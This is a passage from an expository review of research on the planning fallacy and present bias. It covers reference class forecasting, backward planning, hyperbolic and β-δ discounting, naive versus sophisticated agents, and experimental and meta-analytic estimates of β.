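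The model could also explain why people are often not optimistic about short laboratory tasks. If they have to stay in the laboratory anyway, they gain little from believing that the task will be quick. In another of Byram's experiments, people who built a computer stand predicted 48 minutes on average and took 76. Brunnermeier and colleagues infer that these people could leave when they finished, since each was tested alone. But the stand also took much longer to finish than an anagram, and Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie would expect people to underestimate a longer task.

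A 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch provides another test. Participants in a course could set their own deadlines for three papers, and on average they chose dates 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of term. These deadlines constrained them but were later than evenly spaced ones, and participants with evenly spaced deadlines got better grades. The model implies this pattern if people are fairly realistic when they set a deadline and grow more optimistic once they start. People who only partly foresee their own present bias might show the same pattern.

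Two findings count against the model. Changing how a researcher asks for a prediction doesn't change what people gain from an illusion, so under the model the prediction should stay the same, but it changed in the tutorial experiment. The model also implies that people who become more realistic should start sooner, but the students with more realistic predictions finished no earlier than the rest. All the experiments were published before the model, and it has not yet passed a test designed for it.

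### What the remedies reveal

We can test a possible cause of optimistic plans by trying a remedy that would remove it. The simplest remedy is to remind people that they usually run late. In Friesdorf's first study, students who had just reported how late they usually finished predicted that a new project would take 12.1 days, and students who hadn't predicted 11.7. The difference was not statistically significant. A second study also found that reminders had no effect. So people don't make optimistic plans just because they have forgotten that they usually run late.

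*Reference class forecasting* goes further by requiring the forecaster to choose a class of similar finished projects, list how they turned out, and place the new project within that range. Consultants used it in 2004 to review plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The estimated cost was £320 million, including a reserve of £64 million. Based on past projects, the consultants calculated that a budget of £400 million was needed for an 80 per cent chance of covering the cost. The trams opened three years late, in 2014, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices.

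The method is useful for public works because it doesn't depend on why forecasts are low. It raises honest and dishonest estimates by the same amount, so we can't tell from its success which kind it corrected. We might learn more from personal projects, where people have less reason to lie. Friesdorf tested the method on such projects in four experiments with 1,425 people. Those who used it recalled several similar projects before making their predictions. Predictions became less optimistic in three of the experiments. In the last experiment, people in the comparison groups finished 0.44 days later than they had predicted, while those who used the method finished 0.42 days earlier than predicted.

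The outside view made people more cautious, but this looks more like overcorrection than better judgement. In many of the groups where the method worked, people's predictions were unrelated to the average of the records they had just recalled. They seem to have added some time for safety, or guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

Splitting a task into its parts, or *unpacking* it, should help if people's plans leave out steps. According to the review in *Backward planning*, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that unpacking helped, but two earlier studies found no benefit. It seems to help less when a task has few parts, when the parts are easy or when the task is far off. Sometimes a more detailed plan makes people more optimistic. The inside view would explain this, because a more detailed plan can also be a more convincing story.

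Planning backwards from the finish is meant to disrupt that story. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin tested it in four experiments, two with imagined tasks and two with people's own projects. The table shows how long before the deadline people expected to finish.

| Task | Planned backwards | Planned forwards | No direction given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
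| Imagined school paper | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online participants' own projects | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners expected to finish later in all four experiments, but only the last experiment recorded when people did finish. Among those who completed their projects, backward planners finished 0.2 days later than they had predicted, forward planners 1.9 days later, and people given no instructions about direction 1.2 days later. The researchers conclude that backward planning made predictions more realistic. Yet the backward planners who completed their projects had predicted finishing only 0.2 days later than the group without instructions, and they finished almost a day earlier. The difference in finishing times wasn't statistically reliable, but much of the apparent gain in realism may have come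 from finishing sooner.

It's also unclear why backward planning works. It led people to expect more obstacles in the two imagined tasks, but not in their own projects. In 2000 Koole and Spijker found that making concrete plans led people to predict earlier finishes, but moved their actual finishes earlier by even more. The gap between prediction and result shrank mainly because people acted differently, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that a remedy corrected a belief.

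### What an observer can infer from a plan

The inside view is the best-supported explanation for optimistic plans in personal projects, and the wish to finish seems to make the error worse. Faulty memory explains errors better for tasks that take minutes than for those that take weeks. The wish to impress matters in some settings. For large public works, nobody has cleanly separated the effects of honest optimism from those of deception and selection. It is plausible that optimistic plans are a pleasant illusion, but most of the evidence for this also fits simpler explanations.

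Suppose a translator promises a job for Friday and delivers it the following Tuesday. If they underestimated the work, the late delivery is weak evidence about how much they value punctuality, and they would probably start sooner or promise a later date once they learned how long such jobs take. If they knew they couldn't finish by Friday and promised it only to win the work, the promise shows that they wanted the job more than they wanted to be candid. If they believed they could finish by Friday because the belief was pleasant, they may value both punctuality and a week without dread. In slides on their model, Brunnermeier and colleagues contrast this last case with present bias, where delay makes people worse off. In their model, the illusion behind the delay leaves people better off on average, so an assistant that insisted on accurate forecasts could make the translator more punctual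 but less happy.

An observer can try to tell these cases apart by asking for the prediction anonymously, paying for accuracy, or showing the translator the record of similar jobs, and seeing what changes. The observer also needs a sound estimate of how long the work should take, and outsiders make mistakes too. In *More time, more work* (Goswami and Urminsky, 2020), people solved a jigsaw puzzle with a limit of either 5 or 15 minutes, and took an average of 2.2 and 2.8 minutes respectively. About 600 other people estimated these times and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Although they knew that the limits had been assigned at random, they guessed 3.5 minutes for the short limit and 6.9 for the long one. An observer who makes the same mistake will overestimate the work in a job with a distant deadline, and may interpret a sensible late start as indifference.

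## How hyperbolic discounting leads people to abandon their plans

People can also fall behind without misjudging the work. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April, most people would be tempted to put the work off, even though they know it will then take an hour longer. They have learned nothing new since February, but the two dates are now closer, which changes how much weight they give each one.

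### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the weight of a reward that is t days away. (The unit could equally be weeks or years.) Three forms matter here:

- exponential: γ^t
- hyperbolic: 1/(1 + kt)
- β-δ: 1 for a reward today, and βδ^t for any later one

Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting multiplies the weight by the same γ. A hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, and a larger k makes it steeper. In the β-δ form, everything later than today loses a fixed share of its weight, and discounting is exponential after that. A smaller β means a stronger present bias, and there is none if β is 1.

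The table shows how much of its weight a reward keeps when it moves one day further away.

| Discount function | From today to tomorrow | From day 1 to day 2 | From day 30 to day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 50% | 67% | 97% |
| β-δ, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.98 | 49% | 98% | 98% |

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the β-δ form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the conflict between a person's present and future wishes. He adopted it because it imitates a hyperbola but is nearly as simple mathematically as exponential discounting. The psychiatrist George Ainslie objects in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that economists chose it more because it is mathematically convenient than because it fits experience.

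### How a preference reverses

Evans and colleagues illustrate the hyperbolic case with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. With k = 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later they change their mind and take the $100. (A k this large keeps the arithmetic simple, but few people would sell a promise of $100 next month for $3.23.)

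The person changes their mind nine days before the smaller payment, when the $100 and the $110 are both worth 10 (100/10 and 110/11). Before then they prefer to wait for the $110, and afterwards they prefer the $100.

Someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 also reverses their preference, but only on the day the $100 is available. Before then, both sums are in the future and β halves them equally, so the person values the $110 at $55 and the $100 at $50. On the day itself, the $100 counts in full, while the $110 is still valued at $55. An observer who asked the person every morning which sum they preferred could therefore tell the two forms of discounting apart in this case, even though the person takes the $100 under both.

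Under exponential discounting, the preference never reverses, because the later sum is always worth 1.1 × γ times as much as the earlier one, however far off the two payments are. A person always waits for the later sum if their γ is above about 0.91 and always takes the earlier one if it is below that.

### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans consistent

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only kind under which people always stick to their plans. His proof uses the calculus of variations, but the argument is short if time is counted in whole days. If d(t) is the weight of a reward t days away, a choice between rewards on two neighbouring days depends on the ratio of their weights, d(t + 1)/d(t). Tomorrow both days will be one day closer, and the ratio will be d(t)/d(t − 1). If the two ratios differ,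 the person's preference between some pair of rewards will reverse by tomorrow. Such reversals are impossible only if the ratio is the same for every pair of neighbouring days. If that ratio is γ, then since d(0) is 1, d(1) is γ, d(2) is γ², and so on, which is the exponential function.

The theorem doesn't depend on how patient people are. Someone with γ = 0.1 is extremely impatient, but they take the $100 whether the choice is about today or next month, so they never abandon a plan. The theorem also applies only to discounting by distance from the present. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September. If he looks forward to it because that is his birthday, he can give the date as much extra weight as he likes, and the weight won't change as the date approaches. His plans become inconsistent only if the champagne gains weight merely by getting nearer.

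For people who don't discount exponentially, the best plan depends on when they judge it. To predict what they'll do, an observer also has to know how they deal with their own changes of mind.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two kinds of people with the same present bias. *Naive* people believe they will keep wanting what they want now. *Sophisticated* people know their preferences will change, predict how they will act then, and choose the option they now think best given that prediction. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) adds a third kind, the *resolute* agent, who keeps to the first plan even when they no longer prefer it.

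They show how the three differ with an example about a gym. A person can buy a membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home, which has a reward of 0. Buyers can then exercise, at −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, at +30, or they can go home after all. The discount function is hyperbolic with k = 1, so rewards now, one step away and two steps away have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. From the start, the full plan is worth

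−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

That beats going home straight away, which is worth 0, and buying a membership without using it, which is worth −1. Once the person has bought the membership, its price is in the past and everything else is one step nearer. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is still worth 0, so the person now prefers it. What they do next depends on which kind of person they are.

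| Agent | Behaviour | Value from the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Never buys the membership | 0 |

The naive person pays for a membership they don't use. The sophisticated person foresees going home, so they see the choice as one between an unused membership and none. The naive, sophisticated and resolute people all have the same reward function and discount function, but they behave differently.

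None of this could happen with exponential discounting. At the start, the full plan would be worth −1 + γ(30γ − 16), which can be positive only if 30γ − 16, the value of exercising when the agent is at the gym, is positive. Anyone who thought the membership worth buying would therefore use it, and the three kinds of agent would act alike.

To predict what a resolute person will do, an observer has to know when they made their plan. Suppose a resolute person receives the same membership as a present from a friend. They start planning at the gym door, where exercising is worth −1, so they go home. A resolute person who bought the membership exercises, even though both are at the gym door with the same choices and future rewards. Strotz thought it irrational to follow an old plan only because it was once the best one, and his paper considers other ways of coping with a change of mind.

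Real people probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. They join alcohol clinics and savings clubs that restrict their future choices, which would make no sense if they expected to stick to their plans anyway, but they also keep predicting that tomorrow they'll have the willpower to quit smoking. O'Donoghue and Rabin see elements of both in such behavior. Economists model the mixture by assuming that people know they are present-biased but underestimate how much. A person whose β is 0.5 might expect it to be 0.8 next week.

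### When foresight helps and when it hurts

Foresight doesn't always lead to better choices. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main examples, a cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday (with a value of 3), a good one next week (5), a great one the week after (8) and the best one in the fourth week (13). Everyone has δ = 1, and the naive and sophisticated people have β = 0.5.

In the first example, a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it. Someone without present bias writes it on the first Saturday and misses the mediocre film. To someone with present bias, future losses feel half as large. A naive person with this bias compares losing 3 today with losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and goes to the cinema. They do the same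 on the next two Saturdays, when they compare 5 with 4 and then 8 with 6.5, so they end up missing the best film. A sophisticated person can work out in advance that they would put the report off on the third Saturday. On the second, they therefore choose between losing 5 now and losing 13 in two weeks, which feels like 6.5, so they write the report.

In the second example, the person has one free ticket and no money for another, and foresight makes the outcome worse. The naive person plans to wait for the best film, but on the third Saturday uses the ticket on the great one, because seeing it now is worth 8 and waiting is worth only 6.5. The sophisticated person foresees that they would do the same on the third Saturday. Waiting on the second Saturday is therefore worth only half of 8, so they would use the ticket then. By the same reasoning, they use it on the first Saturday instead.

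| Situation | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must miss one film to write a report | Writes in week 1 | Writes in week 4 | Writes in week 2 |
| Can see only one film | Goes in week 4 | Goes in week 3 | Goes in week 1 |

A sophisticated person may even finish work earlier than someone with no present bias. In a third example, a paper would turn out best if written on Saturday or Sunday, and Saturday is the best day overall because Sunday has better sport on television. The sophisticated person knows that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write a slightly worse one on Friday night.

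Sophisticated people also have a reason to restrict their own choices. Suppose the gym charged members 2 for not turning up. At the gym door, exercising would still be worth −1, but going home would now be worth −2, so a sophisticated person would exercise. Knowing this in advance, they would buy a membership that they would refuse without the penalty. A naive person would see no use for the penalty, though it would work on them as well. Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Laibson argues that pensions and houses restrict people's choices in a similar way, because turning them into cash is slow or costly, but he notes that people have other reasons to hold them.

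A second bias can take the place of the penalty. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) gives the example of a yoga class that takes 10 units of effort and brings a later benefit of 19. A basic membership costs 1 plus 2 for the class, and a deluxe membership costs 4 with the class included. People with β = 0.5 give later outcomes half the weight of present ones. If they know this about themselves, they buy neither membership, because they wouldn't go to the class. But if they also hate to waste money they have spent, and know that too, they buy the deluxe membership. It is worse value, but the thought of wasting 4 will get them to the class, while the thought of wasting 1 would not.

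### A task that always looks better tomorrow

Take a translator with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and a job that costs 8 in effort and pays 12 a day after it is finished. Doing it today is worth

−8 + 0.5 × 12 = −2

Planning to do it tomorrow is worth

0.5 × (−8 + 12) = +2

A naive translator puts the job off until tomorrow and sincerely means to do it then. But tomorrow the numbers are the same, so they put it off again, and without a deadline they never do it. Strotz called this the "mañana effect". A sophisticated translator won't do this job without a deadline either, because doing it today is worth less than leaving it undone. But they don't expect to do it tomorrow, and would welcome a way to commit themselves to doing it.

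A deadline helps only if the penalty for missing it is large enough. Suppose the job is due on Friday, and each evening it remains unfinished from then on, the translator incurs a penalty of 6 the next day. On Friday, doing the job is still worth −2. Leaving it until Saturday is worth 0.5 × (−6 − 8 + 12) = −1, so the naive translator misses the deadline. The comparison is the same each day after that. After a week they have lost 42 to avoid a loss of 8 from doing the job, though each day they planned to lose only 6 more. Only a daily penalty of more than 8 would make them work. A sophisticated translator knows they can't count on doing the job later, so they would finish by Saturday at the latest. They might accept one day's penalty, but two would make waiting worth −4, which is worse than the −2 from doing the job immediately.

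Even a slight bias can have this effect. With β = 0.9, the translator values doing the job today at +2.8, so they would gladly do it if today were the only chance. But they value doing it tomorrow at +3.6, or about +2.9 if a day's delay reduces the benefit by 0.8 before discounting. A naive translator therefore keeps postponing the job. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved more generally that when the unpleasant part of an activity comes first and the benefit later, a small present bias can do great harm to naive people but only slight harm to sophisticated ones. When the pleasure comes first, as with the free cinema ticket, a small bias can do great harm to sophisticated people but only slight harm to naive ones.

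### Plans with many steps

Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren model longer projects as a *task graph*, in which points are stages of the project and arrows are tasks, each with a cost. At every point, a naive person looks for the route to the goal that seems to have the lowest total cost, counting the next task in full and all later ones at β times their cost. If that total is more than β times the reward, they give up. Otherwise, they do the next task and recalculate.

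*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) uses such a graph to show how much can depend on a tiny difference in β. Two runners, Alice and Bob, have two weeks to train for a race. Light training takes 1 unit of effort each week. Hard training takes 3 units in the first week and 9 in the second. Running the race then takes 13 units after two light weeks, 1 after two hard weeks, and 16 after one of each. Finishing it brings a reward of 27.

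Suppose Alice's β is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.51. At the start, two light weeks seem to cost Alice 7.86 and two hard weeks 7.90, so she trains lightly. For Bob the figures are 8.14 and 8.10, so he trains hard. But in the second week, the hard training is due immediately. Continuing it seems to cost Bob 9.51 and switching to light training 9.16, so he switches. On race day, running would cost him 16 for a reward that feels like 13.77, so he gives up. Alice's race costs 13 and her reward feels like 13.23, so she runs. Bob drops out even though he is slightly less biased than Alice. Adding 0.5 to the cost of switching would have kept him to his plan.

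### Late with a correct estimate of the work

The naive translator knows exactly how much work the job takes and is wrong only about when they will do it. If a friend asks each day when the job will be finished, the translator will answer "tomorrow", even though that answer has been wrong many times before. This fits even the strict definition of the planning fallacy, so a psychologist who compared predicted and actual dates would count it as a case. A late job therefore doesn't show whether the person misjudged the work or their own future choices.

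Other mistakes can cause the same delay. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, consider people who are too optimistic about how much else will demand their time. In a simplified version of their model, two people each have ten small tasks to divide between two days. The strain of a day is the square of its total load, so both plan to do five tasks a day. The first has no present bias but doesn't expect interruptions, and on the first day loses as much time as four tasks would take. Still expecting a quiet second day, this person does three tasks and leaves seven, which makes the load seven on both days. The second has no interruptions but has a β of 3/7, or about 0.43. On the first day, this person minimises

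(tasks today)² + 3/7 × (tasks tomorrow)²

and also does three tasks and leaves seven. An observer who counts only finished tasks will see two identical people.

Breig and colleagues suggest showing people their own record of postponing work. Optimists, who underestimated the demands on their time, should learn from it and postpone less. Present-biased people did not misjudge those demands, so they should postpone as much as before, although those who were unaware of their bias may start to want a way to commit themselves in advance. In an experiment, the researchers found signs of both responses.

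A wish for binding deadlines isn't conclusive evidence of present bias either. According to Breig and colleagues, people who are merely optimistic won't pay for them. But in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker describe optimists who set themselves deadlines because they anticipate their own optimism. Finishing times alone aren't conclusive, because Heidhues and Strack (2021) proved in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that a rising rate of completion before a deadline is compatible with any degree of present bias.

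Recording hours as well as dates would help distinguish underestimating the work from procrastinating. Someone who underestimates the work starts when they planned to but needs more hours than they expected, while a naive procrastinator needs the hours they expected but starts late. The people in the last backward-planning experiment estimated their hours well but still finished late. This looks more like procrastination, although more interruptions than they had allowed for would have had the same effect.

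## How strong the evidence for present bias is

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 immediately. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent, but under exponential discounting the rate would be the same for every delay. A hyperbolic curve fits better, but still not well, because its discount parameter k should also be constant and the three answers imply values of 4, 2.3 and 0.57 per year. The length of the wait affected people's answers even less than a hyperbolic curve predicts.

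Every wait in Thaler's question starts on the same day, so the answers can't show a change of mind. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) describes a common design that moves both payments a month later. A person names the sum today that they would value as much as $50 in a month, and then the sum in a month that they would value as much as $50 in two months. If the first sum is smaller, the person gives up more to avoid a month's wait when it starts now, and researchers count that as present bias.

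By 2002, when Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue reviewed the field, many experiments had found inconsistent answers, mostly in the direction of present bias. But the majority can be small. In a Philippine study that Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published in 2006, 47 per cent of people answered inconsistently. Roughly 28 per cent of the whole group were present-biased, and 19 per cent leaned the other way.

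### Why money is a poor test

People can borrow and save, so someone who badly wants to eat out tonight can still choose $110 in a month over $100 today. They can pay for dinner with a credit card, since few cards charge 10 per cent a month. If everyone reasoned like this, their choices would depend on the interest rates they face, not on their impatience. But not everyone does. When Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams explained the argument to participants in 1999 and told them the market interest rates, the participants' choices changed only slightly.

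Another difficulty is that subjects who doubt the researcher will pay them later have a good reason to take the money now. Thaler considered using real payments but asked, "Would subjects believe they would get paid in five years?" In several later experiments, researchers made early and late payments equally reliable and equally easy to collect, and present bias almost disappeared on average.

Choices about money may still be useful evidence. In an experiment with students in China, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found that choices about money predicted smoking, drinking, body mass index and academic performance better than choices about food did. The students were also clearly present-biased about money, taking 7 per cent more of it on the earlier date when they decided on that day than when they decided in advance. The researchers suggest that this result may differ from those of other careful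 studies because the participants in those studies had higher incomes and few problems with self-control.

### Unpleasant work

Augenblick and colleagues replaced money with work, which participants couldn't borrow or save within the experiment. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley to do two dull jobs over seven weeks, copying rows of blurry Greek letters and completing rows in a Tetris game. Each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates. In week 2 they made the same decisions again, but now the earlier share of the work was due that day. A random draw then picked one decision for them to carry out. Everyone who completed the experiment received $100 in week 7, however they had divided the work.

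The analysis covers 80 of these people. A week ahead, they allocated an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2, but on the day itself they allocated 24.1, or 9 per cent fewer. That corresponds to a β of 0.89. Most of them also divided sums of cash between dates, with immediate payments made in the laboratory, and for money β was 0.97. Their choices about money imply a yearly discount rate of between 40 and 140 per cent, so they don't seem to have been comparing the offers with market interest rates.

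People varied a lot around these averages. By the researchers' measure, 56 per cent were present-biased about work, but 29 per cent had the opposite bias and did more on the day than they had planned. People's bias about work was also almost uncorrelated with their bias about money (−0.05). An observer therefore shouldn't assume that a β measured from someone's savings applies to their deadlines.

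Augenblick and colleagues give evidence against two other explanations, that participants ran out of time or found the work harder than they expected. On average, participants had about eight hours left when they made the second decision, and they had done ten tasks of each job before every decision. A more serious limitation is that the effect shrank. The average difference was 2.5 tasks in the first three-week block but 1.6 across that block and a second with the same structure, so it must have fallen to about 0.7 in the second. The participants may also have been unusually patient, since they had volunteered to wait seven weeks for most of their pay.

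*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) tested whether people foresee this change in themselves. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when the work was immediate. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. The β-δ form implies this kind of drop between today and every later date.

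People largely failed to predict this drop. In one version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that people understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. Someone with a β of 0.83 would then expect it to be about 0.97 or 0.98, which is close to complete naivety.

### Gym members

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's 2006 analysis of the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Members with monthly contracts, who paid extra for the right to cancel each month, were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a year.

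This looks like the naive person who buys a membership, goes home, and then keeps putting off cancelling it. But the records don't include members' forecasts of their own attendance, and other explanations fit them. Members may have overestimated how easily they would fit exercise into their week. A sophisticated person might also choose a flat fee because it makes each further visit free.

To distinguish such cases, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to forecast how often they would come over four weeks at different payments, from $0 to $12 a visit. Members also stated how much each payment scheme was worth to them, and the researchers recorded their actual visits. If a member expects to come eight times, raising the payment by $1 a visit should be worth about $8 to them. If they would give $12 for the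 raise, the other $4 must be the value they place on the added incentive to exercise, which means that they expect to exercise less than they would like.

On average, members did value the push, at $1.78 to $3.00 for each extra visit. They also came less often than they had forecast. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average member had a β of 0.55 but believed it to be 0.84, which means that members knew they were present-biased but underestimated how much. A β of 0.55 is far below the laboratory figures, but part of the difference may come from the method. The estimate depends on the gap between forecast and actual visits, and people who are too optimistic about their free time would overestimate their visits even without present bias.

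### Averages across studies

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. Participants in these studies divided a budget of money or work between two dates instead of choosing one date or the other. The average β was 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for work. A simpler average, which gives more precise estimates more weight, was 0.99 for money and 0.91 for work. With either method, the average for money is close to 1, which means no present bias.

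They also looked for signs that researchers or journals had held back unwelcome results. If nobody had, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the true value. But among the experiments on work, the less precise ones reported more present bias. Two methods of correcting for this give a β for work of 0.90 and 0.93, which is still clear evidence of present bias. A third method extrapolates to a perfectly precise study and gives 0.99, which is indistinguishable from no present bias. It is hard to know which correction to believe with only 24 estimates for work, from nine studies.

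*How Soon is Now?*, a study with 494 participants in Kenya, argues that some experiments on money may have missed present bias because their "now" wasn't immediate. Researchers had often added a short delay before the first payment so that early and late payments would be equally troublesome to collect. The comparison by Imai and colleagues supports this objection to some extent, since β for money was lower in studies that paid people by the end of the session than in those that paid later the same day. But Augenblick and colleagues paid cash on the spot and still found little bias.

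A newer and larger review, Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025), covered 86 studies and found more present bias. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β for money at 0.938 (confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For all other rewards, they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no evidence of selective reporting. They report that present bias is stronger for work than for money, and strongest for other rewards such as real consumption.

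| Source | β for money | β for other things |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.89 (work) |
| Augenblick and Rabin | not estimated | 0.83 (work) |
| Carrera and colleagues | not estimated | 0.55 (gym visits) |
| Imai and colleagues, average | 0.98 | 0.88 (work) |
| Cheung and colleagues, average | 0.94 | 0.75 (all non-monetary rewards) |

The milder figures can still matter, since a β of 0.9 was enough to stop the naive translator from ever doing a worthwhile job.

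### Paying to restrict one's own choices

Economists often treat *demand for commitment*, a wish to restrict one's later choices, as a sign of sophistication. In week 4 of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let participants give a 90 per cent chance of being carried out either to the plan they were making that day or to the one they would make when the work was due. Neither option cost anything, and 47 of the 80 participants favoured the earlier plan.

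Fifty-nine per cent chose to commit, but about half would have done so if everyone had been indifferent and picked at random. Few people had a strong preference. When the earlier plan cost 25 cents, 91 per cent preferred to stay flexible, and when flexibility cost 25 cents, 90 per cent preferred the earlier plan. It is better evidence that those who committed had been more present-biased in the first three weeks, with an average β of 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the others. Present bias about money didn't reliably predict who committed.

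This result seems to conflict with Augenblick and Rabin's finding that people barely foresee their bias. Perhaps people will accept a free restriction even if they only slightly suspect that they are biased, which is about the level of awareness Augenblick and Rabin measured.

Carrera and colleagues found a more troubling pattern among gym members. They offered members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in four weeks. Choosing the second offer can only lose a member money, so the obvious reason to choose it is to put pressure on oneself to go. Of the members, 49 per cent chose it, and 64 per cent did so when the target was 8 visits. But when the researchers offered $80 only if members came *fewer* than a certain number of times, between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. Very few people can need help both to exercise more and to exercise less, yet Carrera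 and colleagues report in a later summary that about half of those who took the first kind of contract also took the second.

The researchers' checks indicate that simple confusion between the two contracts doesn't explain this. They think many people misjudge what such an offer is worth, and that some overvalue it and so accept offers they would decline on careful reflection. Two other results support this explanation. Members who took the contracts were no more present-biased than the rest. When the researchers showed members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits, members became more aware of their bias but less interested in the contracts. Members who doubt they will come 12 times have good reason to worry about losing the $80.

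Members randomly offered the 12-visit contract made 3.5 more visits than they otherwise would have. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose that contract were worse off by the equivalent of $18.69 on average, because many missed the target and others crowded their visits into the last days.

*When Commitment Fails* describes a similar result with savings. In its experiment, people on low incomes could open an account with a regular savings plan and choose their own penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of the clients broke their plan and lost money. They may have set the penalty too low to keep themselves to the plan, a mistake that partly naive people would make. An observer who sees someone sign a binding contract can't safely conclude that the person understands their own bias, or even has one.

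### Waiting as a gamble

Steep discounting at short delays needn't be a bias. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that it can be a sound response to an unknown risk that a reward will never arrive. Suppose the reward disappears at a constant rate λ per day. If the person knew λ, the chance that the reward survives for t days would be exp(−λt), which is exponential discounting. Now suppose they don't know λ, and that high rates seem exponentially less likely to them than low ones, with an average of k. The chance of survival is then an average over all possible rates:

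∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) × exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), with λ running from 0 to infinity

This is exactly the hyperbolic curve, because a reward that survives the first few weeks probably faces a low risk, so it is less likely to be lost in the weeks after that.

An unknown risk can make people impatient about near rewards and patient about distant ones, but it gives them no reason to drop a plan when the day comes. The same mathematics shows this. Suppose someone with k = 1 chooses $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, and thirty days later the offer still stands. Because the offer has lasted, their estimate of the daily risk has fallen from 1 to 1/31. The $110 is now worth 110 × 31/32, or about $107, so they keep waiting. Participants in the experiments on unpleasant work, however, did revise their plans, and they received the same bonus whichever week they worked.

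Some apparent present bias may be a taste for certainty, because usually only immediate rewards are certain. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger reported in 2012 that people favoured an early payment when it was certain and the later one had an 80 per cent chance of arriving. People were more patient when the chances were 50 and 40 per cent, although the later payment was again four-fifths as likely as the earlier one.

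If so, most laboratory experiments measure present bias under conditions that weaken it. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, each decision made in week 2 had only a 9 per cent chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to count than when it might not. Real deadlines usually involve choices that count, so the laboratory averages may understate present bias.

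### The difficulty of valuing delayed sums

People may also discount hyperbolically because it is hard to work out what a delayed sum is worth. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. Their 500 participants valued ordinary delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments that required a similar calculation, such as $50 reduced by 4 per cent 12 times. The immediate payment in this example is worth $30.64, and participants who gave a different value risked losing money.

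When payments shrank in steps but involved no wait, people undervalued those that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, so their answers followed nearly the same curve as their answers about real delays. Their apparent impatience declined with the number of steps 86 per cent as strongly as it did with the length of a real delay. Fitting the β-δ model to these payments gives a β of 0.85. People who made larger errors on them also tended to value delayed payments in the same way, with a correlation of 0.34.

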